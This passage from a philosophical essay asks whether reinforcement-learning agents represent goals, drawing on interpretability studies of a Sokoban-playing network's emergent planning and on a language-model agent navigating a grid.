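Abel and Ho take goals to be representations that control rational behaviour and combine with new knowledge, and they cite devaluation experiments as tests for goals. But a reward function can represent a goal without being part of the program it trains. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that a program in an ordinary reward-learning problem receives rewards without having access to the function that produces them. They contrast such programs with ones that take a code for a goal as input, along with the present situation. If someone gives one of these goal-coded programs a new code, it will head somewhere else.

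The coin program had no such input, and its training gave it little reason to develop a way of distinguishing the coin from the end of the level. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that agents ignore differences that don't matter to their goals. If you only want to get to the park, you can treat all the routes there as the same, but if you also want coffee, you need to know which ones pass the café. Reward might therefore produce a richer representation in a game that can't be won without one.

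### Plans inside a box-pushing program

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a program that had learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. Its designers had not given it a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

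Bush and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each square of the board to predict from the program's internal activity whether the program would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second set of classifiers predicted the program's own path. Both sets did far better than classifiers given only the board, so the program had already computed something about its future moves. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

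The program might have contained this information without using it. To test this, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route, which the program normally took, and a long one. They then changed the program's inner activity, adding the pattern for "never" at squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they added patterns for the program's own path, it solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of its three layers they changed. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in about 30 per cent. When they added patterns for a box's route instead, the success rates for the three layers were 56, 73 and 81 per cent, compared with 32, 31 and 4 per cent for random patterns.

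The program seemed to build its plans step by step, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to change them when a route was blocked. Its plans improved when the experimenters made it stand still for five moves. During training, this extra time began to help it solve more puzzles at about the point when the classifiers could first read its plans well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had reported a plan in a similar program that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. That program sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. This gave it more time to compute, and training had encouraged the habit.

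Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found connections that encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. So a program can learn a model even when its training method doesn't supply one, and we can't tell from the method alone whether a program represents the results of its moves.

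Language models may represent goals too, though they are trained mostly on text rather than by reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined one navigating a grid. The model's internal activity contained a rough map of where it and the goal were, and its moves broadly fitted that map. The paper concludes that we need to examine such systems' internal workings as well as their behaviour to find out how they represent and pursue goals.

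The box-pushing programs show that past success can produce representations that guide action. Reward strengthened whatever helped to solve puzzles, and plans helped. This supports philosophers such as Millikan and Papineau, who think that an inner state can owe its content to a history of success. The coin program and the box-pushing program both owe their skills to reward, but only the box-pushing program is known to represent what it is going to do. Butlin would say that both have goals. Someone who thinks that acting for a goal requires representing it has good evidence only that the box-pushing program acts for one.

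Even that evidence is mostly about means, because the experimenters changed which route the program took, but both routes led to a target. The program might represent a box on a target as the result to achieve, or its plans might just be chains of pushes that happen to end at squares of a certain kind. Experimenters could test this by changing which square the program treats as a target, without changing the board, and seeing whether it makes a new plan to get a box there. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose program would learn to plan in any environment. Their main program was also unusually easy to examine, because its inner activity is laid out square by square like the board.
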